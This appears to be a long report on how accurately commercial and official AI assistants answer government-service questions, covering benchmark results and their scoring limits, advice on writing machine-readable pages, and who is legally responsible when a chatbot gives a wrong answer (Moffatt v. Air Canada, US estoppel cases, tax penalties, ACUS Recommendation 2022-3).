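Many people ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about government services, or read the AI-written summary above their search results, and never open a government chatbot. These assistants draw on official pages, but no public body controls the answers or sees what people asked. Researchers have tested them on government questions from several countries. The scores depend heavily on how the researchers marked the answers and whether the assistant searched the web.

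### How many people ask

In Britain, 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and 75% of online adults read AI search summaries at least sometimes. The Government Digital Service cited these figures from the regulator Ofcom when it launched GOV.UK Chat. Half of Americans had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026).

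Figures on government questions are scarcer. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) cites a survey in which 21% of Australians had used generative AI to find information about government services. It also cites a Google study of 15 million interactions with the company's AI products. In the United States, the share of those interactions about government services and civic obligations was nearly twenty times the share of time people spend on them. About half of these conversations happened outside working hours, when few agencies answer the phone.

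About two-thirds of visits to GOV.UK in 2025 still came from search engines, according to the Government Digital Service's *How people used GOV.UK in 2025* (2026). Visits from AI sites rose noticeably, and Leary estimates that 3.4 million ChatGPT sessions that year involved content from the Department for Business and Trade.

Visit counts understate how many people depend on a page, because those who read an AI answer often stop there. Jordan and colleagues cite Pew Research Center's finding that Google users clicked through to a website 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. The Department for Education's *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey?* (2026) reports that the department's pages appeared more often in AI-assisted search while visits flattened or dipped. A department that relies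 on visitor numbers and feedback forms could therefore fail to notice a confusing page just as more people come to depend on it.

### How CitizenQuery-UK works

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, worked with NASA researchers on a test called CitizenQuery-UK. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 2026) downloaded 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and reference answers from them. The model wrote for invented people who differed in age, education, income, digital skill and region, and it imitated the style of real posts on Reddit and other forums. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects from benefits to immigration, and three people checked a sample of 100.

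The team tested 11 models, asking seven of them 7,355 of the questions and the other four, all from OpenAI, only 500. The models could not search the web, so they answered from what they had learned in training.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then marked the answers. It split each one into separate claims and checked whether the reference answer supported them. Precision is the share of claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines the two:

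score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference contains 10 facts and supports 9 of a model's 12 claims, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is about 0.82. A true claim lowers the score if the reference omits it, so 0.82 does not mean that 82% of the answer was correct, and it is not comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy.

### Good on average, sometimes badly wrong

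The table gives each model's mean and median scores, and how many more claims its answers contained than there were facts in the reference. The last two columns show the results after the researchers gave the models three sample questions and answers to follow.

| Model | Mean | Median | Extra claims | Mean with samples | Extra claims with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 0.86 | 15.9 |
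| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 | 0.84 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 8.4 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 6.6 | 0.86 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 0.82 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.0 | 0.78 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 11.8 | 0.75 | 10.2 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 7.5 | 0.80 | 7.7 |
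| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 8.5 | 0.80 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 0.80 | 7.5 |

Every model's median is well above its mean, because most answers scored highly and a minority scored very low. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96, a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.33. If 85 answers in 100 scored 0.95 and the other 15 scored zero, the mean and spread would be almost the same. Majithia and colleagues call this pattern high variance, though the real scores won't divide so neatly. A person who asks one question can't tell whether the answer is one of the bad ones. The models hardly ever said they didn't know, and without the samples they declined at most 1.4% of questions.

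One of the bad answers was about Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. The Open Data Institute reports that GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, answered that only guardians of a child who had died could get it, and that people who receive other benefits for the child don't qualify. The allowance is paid on top of Child Benefit, so this answer would discourage people who are entitled to it from claiming.

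Another model told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which it isn't. A third said that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order.

### Did shorter answers make the models less accurate?

Researchers showed 11 models three sample answers, and six of the models then made fewer claims. Five of those six scored lower, by between 0.006 and 0.045, while the sixth, ChatGPT 5.2, scored slightly higher. The Open Data Institute says that accuracy dropped when researchers forced models to be more concise, but "forced" is too strong, since the researchers only showed them sample answers.

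A shorter answer can score lower even if everything in it is true, because leaving out a fact lowers recall. The samples may also have changed something besides length. The result is therefore poor evidence that brevity causes errors, though it is a reason to check what a model leaves out when it writes less. Canada's AI Answers also keeps its answers short, and experts found errors in few of them.

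The Open Data Institute also suggests that models asked for concise answers don't put GOV.UK ahead of other sources. But these models had no web access, so they had no sources to choose between.

### A small judge and synthetic questions

The automatic marking looks generous. Claude Haiku 4.5 typically scored 0.92 while making about 17 more claims than the reference had facts. If the reference had 10 facts, Llama 3.1 8B, which did the marking, must have counted at least 23 of Claude's 27 claims as supported by the reference. Either Llama split single facts into several claims, or it accepted claims that the reference didn't contain. Majithia and colleagues compared samples of its marking with human judgments and found only minor differences. Llama also marked its own answers, so its third place may overstate how well it did.

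The reference answers are another weak point. If Qwen made a mistake when writing one from a GOV.UK page, a correct answer would lose marks. The reference answers also go out of date as GOV.UK changes. Real people often leave out important facts or ask about two benefits at once, and questions written from a single page may not reflect this.

All the models now have stronger competitors, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current assistant is wrong. The tested models' lack of web access matters more, because a model that can't search may state a long-standing rule correctly and still give last year's rate, whereas one that searches can find the new rate if it checks the right source.

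### When the assistant can search

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested ten mostly newer models with web search. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 4,097 multiple-choice questions from 576 official pages in the United States, Canada and Australia, and two researchers checked every question. Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scored only if it picked all the correct options and no others.

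The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78% of the questions correctly. On a sample of 150 questions, it scored 77%, while five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93%. Few other studies compare an AI system with people who look things up themselves. But the volunteers came from the researchers' own circle, and someone who has to finish a form that night has less patience. The leading companies have also released stronger models since.

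Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest mean score in CitizenQuery-UK but the lowest score in CIVI, at 45%. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because CitizenQuery-UK gives credit for every supported claim, while CIVI gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong tick.

An Australian question shows how strict this scoring is. Families can still get a childcare subsidy for a child at secondary school if the child needs supervision and is either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. Given the official page, GPT-5.4 stated this rule correctly, but then selected "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision" and missed "13 years of age or under". CIVI counts this as wrong, although a parent who read the explanation would have learned the rule.

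Letting models write their own search queries and try again raised accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points over memory alone. The gain was less than one point when the researchers searched for the question as worded and gave the model the top three results. DeepSeek V3.2 searched for nearly every question, while Gemini 3 Flash searched for 13.5% of them.

Liu and colleagues traced the cause of each wrong answer by giving the model the correct page and asking again. On average, the model had not searched in 34.5% of the failures, and had searched but missed the page in another 37.6%. Once they had the page, the models still failed on fewer than 5% of the questions they had got wrong. So a system that reliably finds the right page should do very well on questions like these. But each question could be answered in full from one page, so CIVI doesn't test how well assistants answer when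 three agencies each publish part of a rule.

Questions about local government were the hardest. Average accuracy was 65.6% on federal questions and 56.7% on local ones, although the models searched more often when answering local questions. The researchers suspect that training data contains less local material.

### Voting deadlines and dead links

In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, the consultants Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven consumer AI tools on behalf of a non-profit, and NPR reported the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI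 and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Election dates change every cycle, so a tool that relies on old information would make more errors on these questions than on questions about birth certificates.

For the RADAR benchmark, Jordan and colleagues at the World Bank asked four models about 20 government services, such as renewing an identity card, in 166 countries. They had two models score whether each answer cited a working official source. They did not score accuracy, because checking the rules in every country would have taken too much work. On a scale of 0 to 3, the average score for citing sources was 2.04 for high-income countries and 1.04 for low-income countries. Answers were detailed nearly everywhere, but those about poorer countries more often gave a wrong or dead official link.

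### Pages that machines can read

Much of the advice on writing for AI tools repeats the advice on writing for people. The New Zealand Government's *Design content for AI and your users* recommends clear headings, short sentences, lists, one topic per page and the most important information first. It draws on a pilot of a government AI assistant but gives no measurements. Jordan and colleagues add that each service should have one authoritative page, with a permanent address and the date of its last update.

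Some formats make rules hard for software to read. A scanned leaflet is an image of text, and an online calculator may show an income limit only after someone fills it in. Governing's commentary *AI Is the New Front Door to Government. The Bots Need Help* advises agencies to also publish the same rules on an ordinary web page.

AI tools also extract single paragraphs from a page, so the Department for Education asks whether each paragraph would still be safe to read alone. In the heating-grant example, "The limit is now £18,000" would fail. "From 1 April 2026, you can get the heating grant if your total income before tax, including pensions, is £18,000 or less" would pass, as long as the same paragraph included any exception for couples. The agency can also add structured data, which are labels in the page's code that identify £18,000 as the income limit and 1 April as the date it took effect.

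Old announcements also need attention. Replying to a reader of Di Tunno and Starr's article, Di Tunno says AI tools sometimes take figures from a press release even when the main guidance has since changed.

There is very little evidence of how much any of this improves the answers. Di Tunno's reply gives one example. Before the department published a page bringing the rules together, Microsoft's Copilot answered that a holiday home needed an energy rating of E or higher to be let out. Afterwards, it answered that the requirement depended on several factors. The team itself judged that the answer had improved, and Copilot could have changed for other reasons.

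Japan's Digital Agency has gone further than most in publishing information in formats meant for AI, but Japan ranks 51st in RADAR. The agency's work is recent, and the ranking also depends on whether software can operate government websites.

A government could test without great expense whether rewriting its pages reduces assistants' errors. It could choose 200 pages on subjects that assistants often get wrong, rewrite a random half of them, and ask several assistants the same questions before and after. If errors fell more on the subjects whose pages were rewritten than on the others, the rewriting would probably be the reason.

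### Is an official chatbot still worth building?

If people already use commercial assistants, a government could let those assistants answer questions and spend its money on web pages. The public AI tools that Canada's auditors tried did better than the tax agency's chatbot. Commercial assistants also aren't limited to one government's information, so ChatGPT can look for the provincial rules that AI Answers doesn't cover.

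The errors can equally support the case for a chatbot that officials control. Officials can make it search every time, limit it to official sources and have it decline when no page covers the question. In CIVI, most wrong answers came from not having the right page, and an official chatbot should have the right page more often. Officials can also correct it quickly, as the Canadian team did on budget day, and read people's questions to learn what confuses them. The British and Canadian teams both say their chatbots beat commercial assistants on government questions, but neither has published a comparison that outsiders can check.

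But a controlled chatbot protects only the people who use it. GOV.UK Chat had a few thousand users in its first weeks, while Leary estimated millions of ChatGPT sessions.

The page is worth correcting because both kinds of assistant draw on it, but a correction does not reach an assistant that answers from memory. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 5% of the federal questions in CIVI, so it could keep repeating an old income limit long after the agency corrected the page.

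## Legal rulings and rules on who answers for a wrong answer

Correcting a page or a chatbot helps the next person who asks, but someone who has already acted on a wrong answer may want compensation or relief from a penalty. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake required an airline to pay a customer. People who rely on a government's mistake usually have weaker rights, especially in the United States.

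### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline has reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot said that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket, then another for the return journey, and applied for the difference between the full and reduced fares.

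Air Canada would not pay. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, but it was probably scripted, because the conversation predated ChatGPT's release.

Moffatt took the dispute to a body in British Columbia that decides small claims. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, which meant that Moffatt had to prove five things:

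- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement
- relying on it caused a loss

Rivers found all five. The airline owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He said that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

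Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Government chatbots also rely on users to check their answers against other pages. If a court took the same view of a government chatbot, the public body running it could not excuse a wrong answer by pointing out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page.

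Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. He made two arithmetic mistakes, and the damages should have been C$670.88 on his own figures.

### Why governments are different

*Moffatt* has limited authority even for companies. It is not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes. In a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

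Air Canada gave no evidence about the chatbot and did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Rivers therefore never had to decide whether a clear term or warning would have protected the airline.

A person who asks a tax agency about a deduction is not its customer in the way Moffatt was Air Canada's, and would need another basis for a duty of care. The remedy is also harder to apply to government, because an airline is free to give up part of a fare, but a benefits agency may have no legal power to pay someone whom the law excludes.

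### Uninsured wheat

The US Supreme Court dealt with this difference between companies and governments long before chatbots. In March 1945, farmers in Idaho told a local committee acting for the government's crop insurer that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. But the previous month, the insurer had published a regulation that excluded wheat reseeded in this way, and the farmers did not know about it. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and the insurer refused to pay.

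Idaho's courts ruled for the farmers because a private insurer would have had to pay. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority assumed this was true but still ruled for the government, by five votes to four. The regulation had appeared in the Federal Register, the official journal of federal rules, so it bound the farmers whether or not they had read it.

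Justice Jackson, dissenting, wrote that a farmer who kept up with the Federal Register "would never get time to plant any crops". He also doubted that the farmer would learn much from reading its technical rules. The same objection applies when an agency tells chatbot users that only the underlying law counts.

### A bus driver's pension

The farmers' argument was a form of estoppel, a legal rule that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. The Court returned to estoppel in the case of Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder who received a disability pension for poor eyesight and drove a school bus part-time. Until 1982, he would have lost the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay two years in a row. Congress then reduced this to one year.

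In 1986 Richmond had the chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the old two-year rule and gave him an official form that also stated it. The form had been correct in 1981. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986 and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. As in the first version of the heating-grant example, the specialist accurately repeated an official document that was out of date.

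The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Richmond by seven votes to two in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). The Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and Richmond was not eligible for the money under the statute. The majority worried that officials who disliked a new restriction on benefits could defeat it by telling people it didn't apply to them.

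Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument a "red herring". He reasoned that Congress had already set aside money for the pension programme, so the dispute was only about how to run it. Justice Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that Richmond had asked the right questions and received an official publication in reply. He saw the case as a question of who should pay for the government's error.

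A claim like Moffatt's would not have helped Richmond either. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some wrongdoing by its employees, but it excludes misrepresentation, whether negligent or deliberate. The rule in *Richmond* applied even when the advice increased someone's debt. In 1996, GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that a federal employee had to pay the interest on his pension contributions from 1985 to 1991, although he blamed the delay on official advice.

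The Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed in a case not involving public money. It had never upheld such a claim, and the earlier case of *Montana v. Kennedy* (1961) shows how hard one would be to win. A man argued that he should be a US citizen because a consular official had wrongly told his pregnant mother that she couldn't travel home, so he was born abroad. The Court held that the official's well-meant advice fell far short of misconduct that could help him. A permanent resident whose citizenship was delayed because Emma didn't warn her about a long trip would probably struggle too.

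### Exceptions from Congress

Congress has sometimes given people more protection. A 1989 law protects people who missed out on social security payments because the agency misinformed them about their eligibility. The agency must treat them as having applied on the day it gave the wrong information, or on the day they became eligible, if that was later. An eligible person who delayed applying for eight months because of a wrong answer can therefore recover those months' payments.

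The 1989 provision covers misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration, and a chatbot is neither. A claimant could argue that the employees who approved a scripted answer had provided the information. That argument would be harder to make about a generative chatbot's answer, which no employee had seen.

Congress also passes laws for single individuals. One such law waived a deadline under the pension statute at issue in Richmond for someone a personnel officer had misinformed. Congress could not do this for every misinformed user of a popular chatbot.

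### Penalties for following the Interactive Tax Assistant

A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer generally still owes the correct tax, and may also owe a penalty. Under the main rule, the penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax if an individual's shortfall is more than $5,000 and more than a tenth of the correct bill. Suppose a taxpayer deducts a cost because the Interactive Tax Assistant incorrectly classed it as deductible, as it did for the salesperson considering an MBA, and she pays $6,600 too little on a correct bill of $15,000. She owes the $6,600 plus interest, and a penalty would add $1,320.

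A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing that an accepted legal source supported her position. The eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, the online text of the regulation, lists the only sources that count. They include statutes, regulations, court decisions, formal IRS rulings and even IRS press releases, but not the Interactive Tax Assistant.

The list also matters for an easier test, called "reasonable basis". A position reasonably based on one or more of the listed sources will generally meet this test (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Blank and Osofsky conclude that a taxpayer who relied only on general guidance from an automated tool cannot use the defence.

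Most people would struggle to find these sources. Cauble (2026) notes that taxpayers without expertise are unlikely to consult statutes or regulations and much more likely to use IRS publications, the helpline or the online assistant. Someone misled by the assistant might find a court decision that supported her position, but she would have to do the research that the assistant was meant to make unnecessary.

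The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reasonable cause and good faith exception to section 6662 penalties* (2014) also bars the IRS from imposing these penalties on taxpayers who had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith. The outcome depends on the facts of each case. In October 2021 the IRS said this exception would protect anyone who reasonably relied in good faith on one of its lists of frequently asked questions.

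That announcement did not mention the Interactive Tax Assistant. JD Supra's *IRS updates process for FAQs on new tax legislation* notes that the procedures announced at the same time don't cover other information on the IRS website. Someone misled by the assistant can still argue reasonable cause, but without the express assurance given in the announcement.

Even that assurance covers only penalties. The IRS's *General overview of taxpayer reliance on guidance* warns that people generally cannot rely on the agency's frequently asked questions. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an IRS office that helps taxpayers, says the agency can change its position on them at any time unless it has published them in its official bulletin.

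The IRS must also cancel a penalty caused by its own incorrect written advice, but only if an IRS officer or employee gave the advice in response to a specific written request. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021), the assistant came with a disclaimer that its answers did not count as such advice. The article describes this as unfair to people who cannot afford an expert, because relying on an expert's advice can help a taxpayer avoid a penalty.

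### Legitimate expectation in Britain

English courts will sometimes make a public body keep its word under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. In the tax case *MFK Underwriting* (1990), Lord Justice Bingham said the body's statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". A taxpayer who wanted to rely on an individual answer also had to disclose all relevant facts and make clear that they were asking for a considered ruling.

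In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal ruled that a health authority could not close a building because it had promised a small group of severely disabled patients a home there for life. A chatbot's answer to a member of the public is very different from a specific promise to a few people.

*Gaines-Cooper* (2011) concerned a booklet in which the tax authority explained who counted as resident in the UK. The taxpayers argued that the booklet promised them better treatment than the ordinary law did. The Supreme Court rejected their argument by four to one, although Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, thought the booklet should have been much clearer. Unclear official writing can therefore mislead people and also weaken their legal claim.

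GOV.UK Chat's answer about the winter fuel payment would probably fail Bingham's test. It opened with "No" but then suggested checking the income threshold, which a court could treat as a relevant qualification. The answer about giving a house to a sister was less hedged. But the person asking had not disclosed all the facts or asked for a considered ruling, and the app warns new users that AI can make mistakes.

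English courts also generally won't make a public body do something it has no legal power to do. This would be a problem for the carer in the heating-grant example if legislation set the £18,000 limit. Tax cases can be easier because the authority has some discretion over how it collects tax.

### Good faith in Australia

Australian tax law protects taxpayers more when they rely on a binding public ruling than when they rely on ordinary guidance, such as a web page. A taxpayer who follows a ruling that covers their situation does not have to pay more if the Australian Taxation Office later decides that the ruling was too generous. Someone who makes an honest mistake because a web page was wrong must still pay the correct tax, but the tax office's practice has been not to charge a penalty, and not to charge interest if the person acted reasonably and in good faith.

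Under that approach, the taxpayer with the $6,600 shortfall would pay the $6,600 but not the $1,320 penalty or the interest. She would need to show only that she had followed the official guidance reasonably, without having to find a court decision that supported her. The government would still collect all the tax due, which avoids the Supreme Court's objection in *Richmond* to paying out money that Congress had not authorised.

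This kind of protection could easily cover a chatbot, as long as users can prove what it told them. It would do less for people who spent money because of a wrong answer, since relief from a penalty doesn't reimburse them.

### One wrong answer by page, telephone and chatbot

Suppose the carer in the heating-grant example is told that she qualifies and buys a £1,500 heater, expecting the grant to pay for part of it. The agency then turns her down because her total income is £19,000. What she can prove depends on where she got the answer.

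| | Web page | Telephone | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answer | Staff, before she read it | An employee, during the call | Staff, if scripted; a language model, if generative |
| What she can keep | A printout or saved copy | Notes of the call | A screenshot, or a transcript if the service offers one |
| What the agency may have | Earlier versions of the page | A recording | A log of the conversation |
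| What they may argue about | Whether the page covered her case | What each person said | What she asked and which facts she gave |

A wrong answer on a web page is usually the easiest to prove, because other people saw the same words, but a page is less likely to have told someone that she personally qualified. A telephone adviser or a chatbot may have told her that, but the agency can reply that she never mentioned a relevant fact, such as her pension. If she did mention it to a chatbot, a full transcript would show that she had and that the answer didn't take it into account.

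Responsibility is also less clear when one body answers questions about another's rules. Richmond lost his first appeal partly because the wrong advice he received came from the Navy, not the agency that paid his pension. The appeal board supposed that the agency would have given him the right answer if he had asked. The Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat but does not set the rules on tax or benefits, so a department could make a similar argument. That argument would be weak, because a shared service exists so that people don't have to work out which department to ask.

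None of the three channels makes the carer eligible for the grant. If she had dealt with a company, she could have tried to recover part of the heater's cost, as Moffatt recovered part of the fare. She would have no claim for misrepresentation against a US federal agency. In England she could complain to the agency and then usually to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, but she might get only an apology.

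That remedy can be modest, as a telephone case from April 2026 shows. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Bromley (25 020 452)* (2026), a man complained that a council employee had been unprofessional and given him incorrect information when he rang to change his council tax details. He wanted compensation, an apology and a copy of the call recording. The council partly upheld his complaint, apologised and supplied the recording, but paid no compensation. The ombudsman considered this proportionate and did not investigate. The published decision doesn't say what the incorrect information was or whether the man lost money, so someone with a clear financial loss might get a better remedy.

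In January 2026 the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman added an AI assistant to its website that guides people through making a complaint and explains what types of issue the ombudsman deals with, according to its *News from the Ombudsman* (2026). A wrong answer from the assistant could stop someone from complaining about a mistake by another body.

### What a disclaimer does

Disclaimers have different effects under these rules. In a negligence case, a disclaimer can make it less reasonable to rely on the answer. In a legitimate expectation claim, it can count as a qualification that defeats the expectation. US federal agencies are already hard to hold to their advice, so a disclaimer there is mainly useful for telling people how little protection they have.

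The disclaimer on the Interactive Tax Assistant referred to a numbered section of the tax code and a "specific written request", which few taxpayers would understand. Blank and Osofsky also found that it did not mention the other defences against penalties. A clearer version might be: "This answer may be wrong. If it is, you will still owe the correct tax, and we may charge you a penalty."

Warning people not to rely on a chatbot's answers would be honest, but it might discourage them from using a tool that is usually right. It also fits poorly with how governments promote these tools. New York promoted its chatbot as a source of trusted information but later warned people not to treat its answers as legal advice. An agency that doesn't want people to rely on an answer needs to say what they should rely on. If that is the source page, the page has to be correct and readable.

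### Screenshots, transcripts and chat identifiers

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which Rivers quoted in his ruling. Without the screenshot, Moffatt might have had trouble proving what the chatbot had said, because its answer could have changed after the airline learned of the problem.

LITRG advises people to take screenshots of GOV.UK Chat's answers and reminds them that they are still responsible for following the tax rules. A screenshot is better than no record, but it may leave out the question or an important earlier message, and it is easy to fake. Many people would not think to take one until they learned that the answer was wrong.

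An agency could instead let people download the whole conversation with the date and time. It could also give each conversation a reference number so that staff could find the agency's own copy. This would work even without user accounts, because the user would keep the number and the agency would not need to know who they were. The agency could then check whether a transcript was genuine and see which source pages the chatbot had used.

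An identifier is useless once the agency has deleted the conversation. New York's policy was to delete chatbot data within 30 days, but the IRS normally has three years to question a tax return. Keeping conversations for that long creates a privacy risk, because people type in details of their health, income and immigration status. The agency would need to store less if it gave users a transcript with a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone alters the text. The user could then keep the only copy.

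### Blank and Osofsky's proposals

Blank and Osofsky want agencies to honor some automated answers. They distinguish "unilateral" guidance, which is the same for everyone, from "bilateral" guidance, which depends on information the user enters. Emma's statement about travel by permanent residents was unilateral. The Interactive Tax Assistant's answers are bilateral because users first answer questions about themselves.

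One proposal would let people who reasonably rely on unilateral guidance hold the agency to it. It would not bind the agency to bilateral guidance, because people could enter false or incomplete facts to get the answer they wanted. For example, someone who bought equipment could ignore the requirement that it be for a business and be told the cost was deductible.

Both kinds of guidance would count as a defence against penalties. Blank and Osofsky think this defence is harder to abuse because the taxpayer must still have acted reasonably. Some tax defences also require the taxpayer to disclose the source on the return, which would draw attention to a dubious claim.

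The proposal to bind agencies may help fewer people than it appears to. Blank and Osofsky justify it by saying that users should be able to rely on statements "that do not conflict with formal law". If that phrase limits the proposal, it would exclude people like Richmond, whose form contradicted the statute. The proposal also would not have helped the permanent resident who asked Emma about an eight-month trip, because Emma's answer contained no promise about citizenship that could bind the agency.

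Generative chatbots blur the distinction between unilateral and bilateral answers. An answer to "How long can a permanent resident stay abroad?" looks unilateral, but another person asking it may get different wording. Once someone adds details of their own case, the answer is bilateral. Under this scheme, most detailed answers would therefore protect people only from penalties. A user could also rephrase a question until the chatbot gave a convenient answer and save only that one, which is another reason to keep the whole conversation.

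### What Recommendation 2022-3 adopted

In June 2022, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted a weaker version of these proposals as Recommendation 2022-3, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies*. Three of its paragraphs deal with reliance.

Under paragraph 18, agencies should let users obtain a written record of the conversation, with the date and time. Under paragraph 19, they should consider whether good-faith reliance on an answer should be a defence against a penalty or other consequence, and announce their position prominently. Under paragraph 20, an agency that claims the right to depart from its tool's answers should announce this prominently to users, including in the written record.

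Blank and Osofsky wanted agencies to accept reliance as a defence against penalties, but ACUS only asked them to consider it. ACUS also did not adopt the proposal that unilateral guidance should bind the agency. An agency could follow all three paragraphs by giving users a transcript with a statement at the top that they cannot rely on it. ACUS can only advise, so agencies are free to ignore its recommendations.

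The recommendation on records seems to have had some effect. Blank and Osofsky report that the Interactive Tax Assistant did not offer a downloadable record until ACUS adopted the recommendation. ACUS also called for agencies to publish the questions and answers in tools with programmed responses, and for a public archive of changes. It asked agencies to publish how they develop and maintain tools whose answers change as they learn. That would not show what a generative chatbot told a particular person, so the written record matters even more.

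ACUS returned to the subject two years later in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024), which covers guidance that agencies give to individuals, including how far people can rely on it.

### Would agencies say less?

The main argument against binding agencies to their chatbots' answers is that agencies would then give fewer answers. In *Richmond*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that holding the government to its employees' statements "might create not more reliable advice, but less advice". It reasoned that agencies would restrict what their staff could say, and that people who couldn't afford private advice would suffer most. The Court also expected many claims, some of them invented, which would be expensive to defend even if most failed.

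GOV.UK Chat already declines some questions and answers others badly. If the government had to compensate people for bad answers but not for missing ones, it would have a reason to make the chatbot decline more often. The chatbot would then decline some questions it now answers correctly.

But the Court was thinking of hundreds of thousands of employees, whose conversations no agency could check. An agency can test a chatbot on thousands of questions before launch and search its logs for a known mistake afterwards, so it is fairer to hold the agency responsible for what the chatbot tells people. However, a chatbot can repeat one mistake to far more people than an employee could.

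The likely cost of compensating people for bad answers is hard to estimate, because agencies rarely find out what happens to them afterwards. The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot may have given about 66,000 bad answers in the 2026 tax-filing season. If one in 100 had cost somebody C$500, full compensation would have come to C$330,000. But both the rate and the amount are guesses, and the true total could easily be ten times higher or lower.

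The Court offered no evidence that liability leads to less advice. Researchers could test this by checking whether staff at the social security agency became less willing to discuss eligibility after the 1989 rule took effect. If they did not, the case for extending the rule to the agency's chatbots would be stronger.

Relief from penalties gives agencies less reason to hold back. The taxpayer who underpaid by $6,600 would still owe the tax, and the IRS would give up only a $1,320 penalty for a mistake its own tool had caused. If an agency worried that people would fake conversations to escape penalties, it could check their transcripts against its logs.

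## Records of error correction: from a wrong answer to a corrected page

Cancelling a penalty helps one taxpayer, but the next person to ask the same question may get the same wrong answer unless somebody fixes the cause. That takes six steps:

1. Someone notices that an answer is wrong.
2. Someone works out whether the error came from the page, the search or the model's writing.
3. The problem reaches a person with the authority to fix it.
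4. That person fixes it.
5. Someone tests the repair.
6. The agency tells the people who already got the wrong answer.

Governments have published a fair amount about how they look for wrong answers from their chatbots, much less about whether they corrected the pages, and almost nothing about notifying the people who received those answers.

### Public pages and private conversations

Every visitor can see a mistake on a web page, including journalists, charities and people who know the rule. Pages on GOV.UK also list their own updates, and outsiders can check those lists against the text. One independent website compares versions of GOV.UK pages word by word. On that site, the official note for the November 2024 update to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* (2023) mentions only the start of a new trial, but the comparison shows that the name of the ministry in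 charge also changed. That change was harmless, but an outsider could spot a new income limit in the same way.

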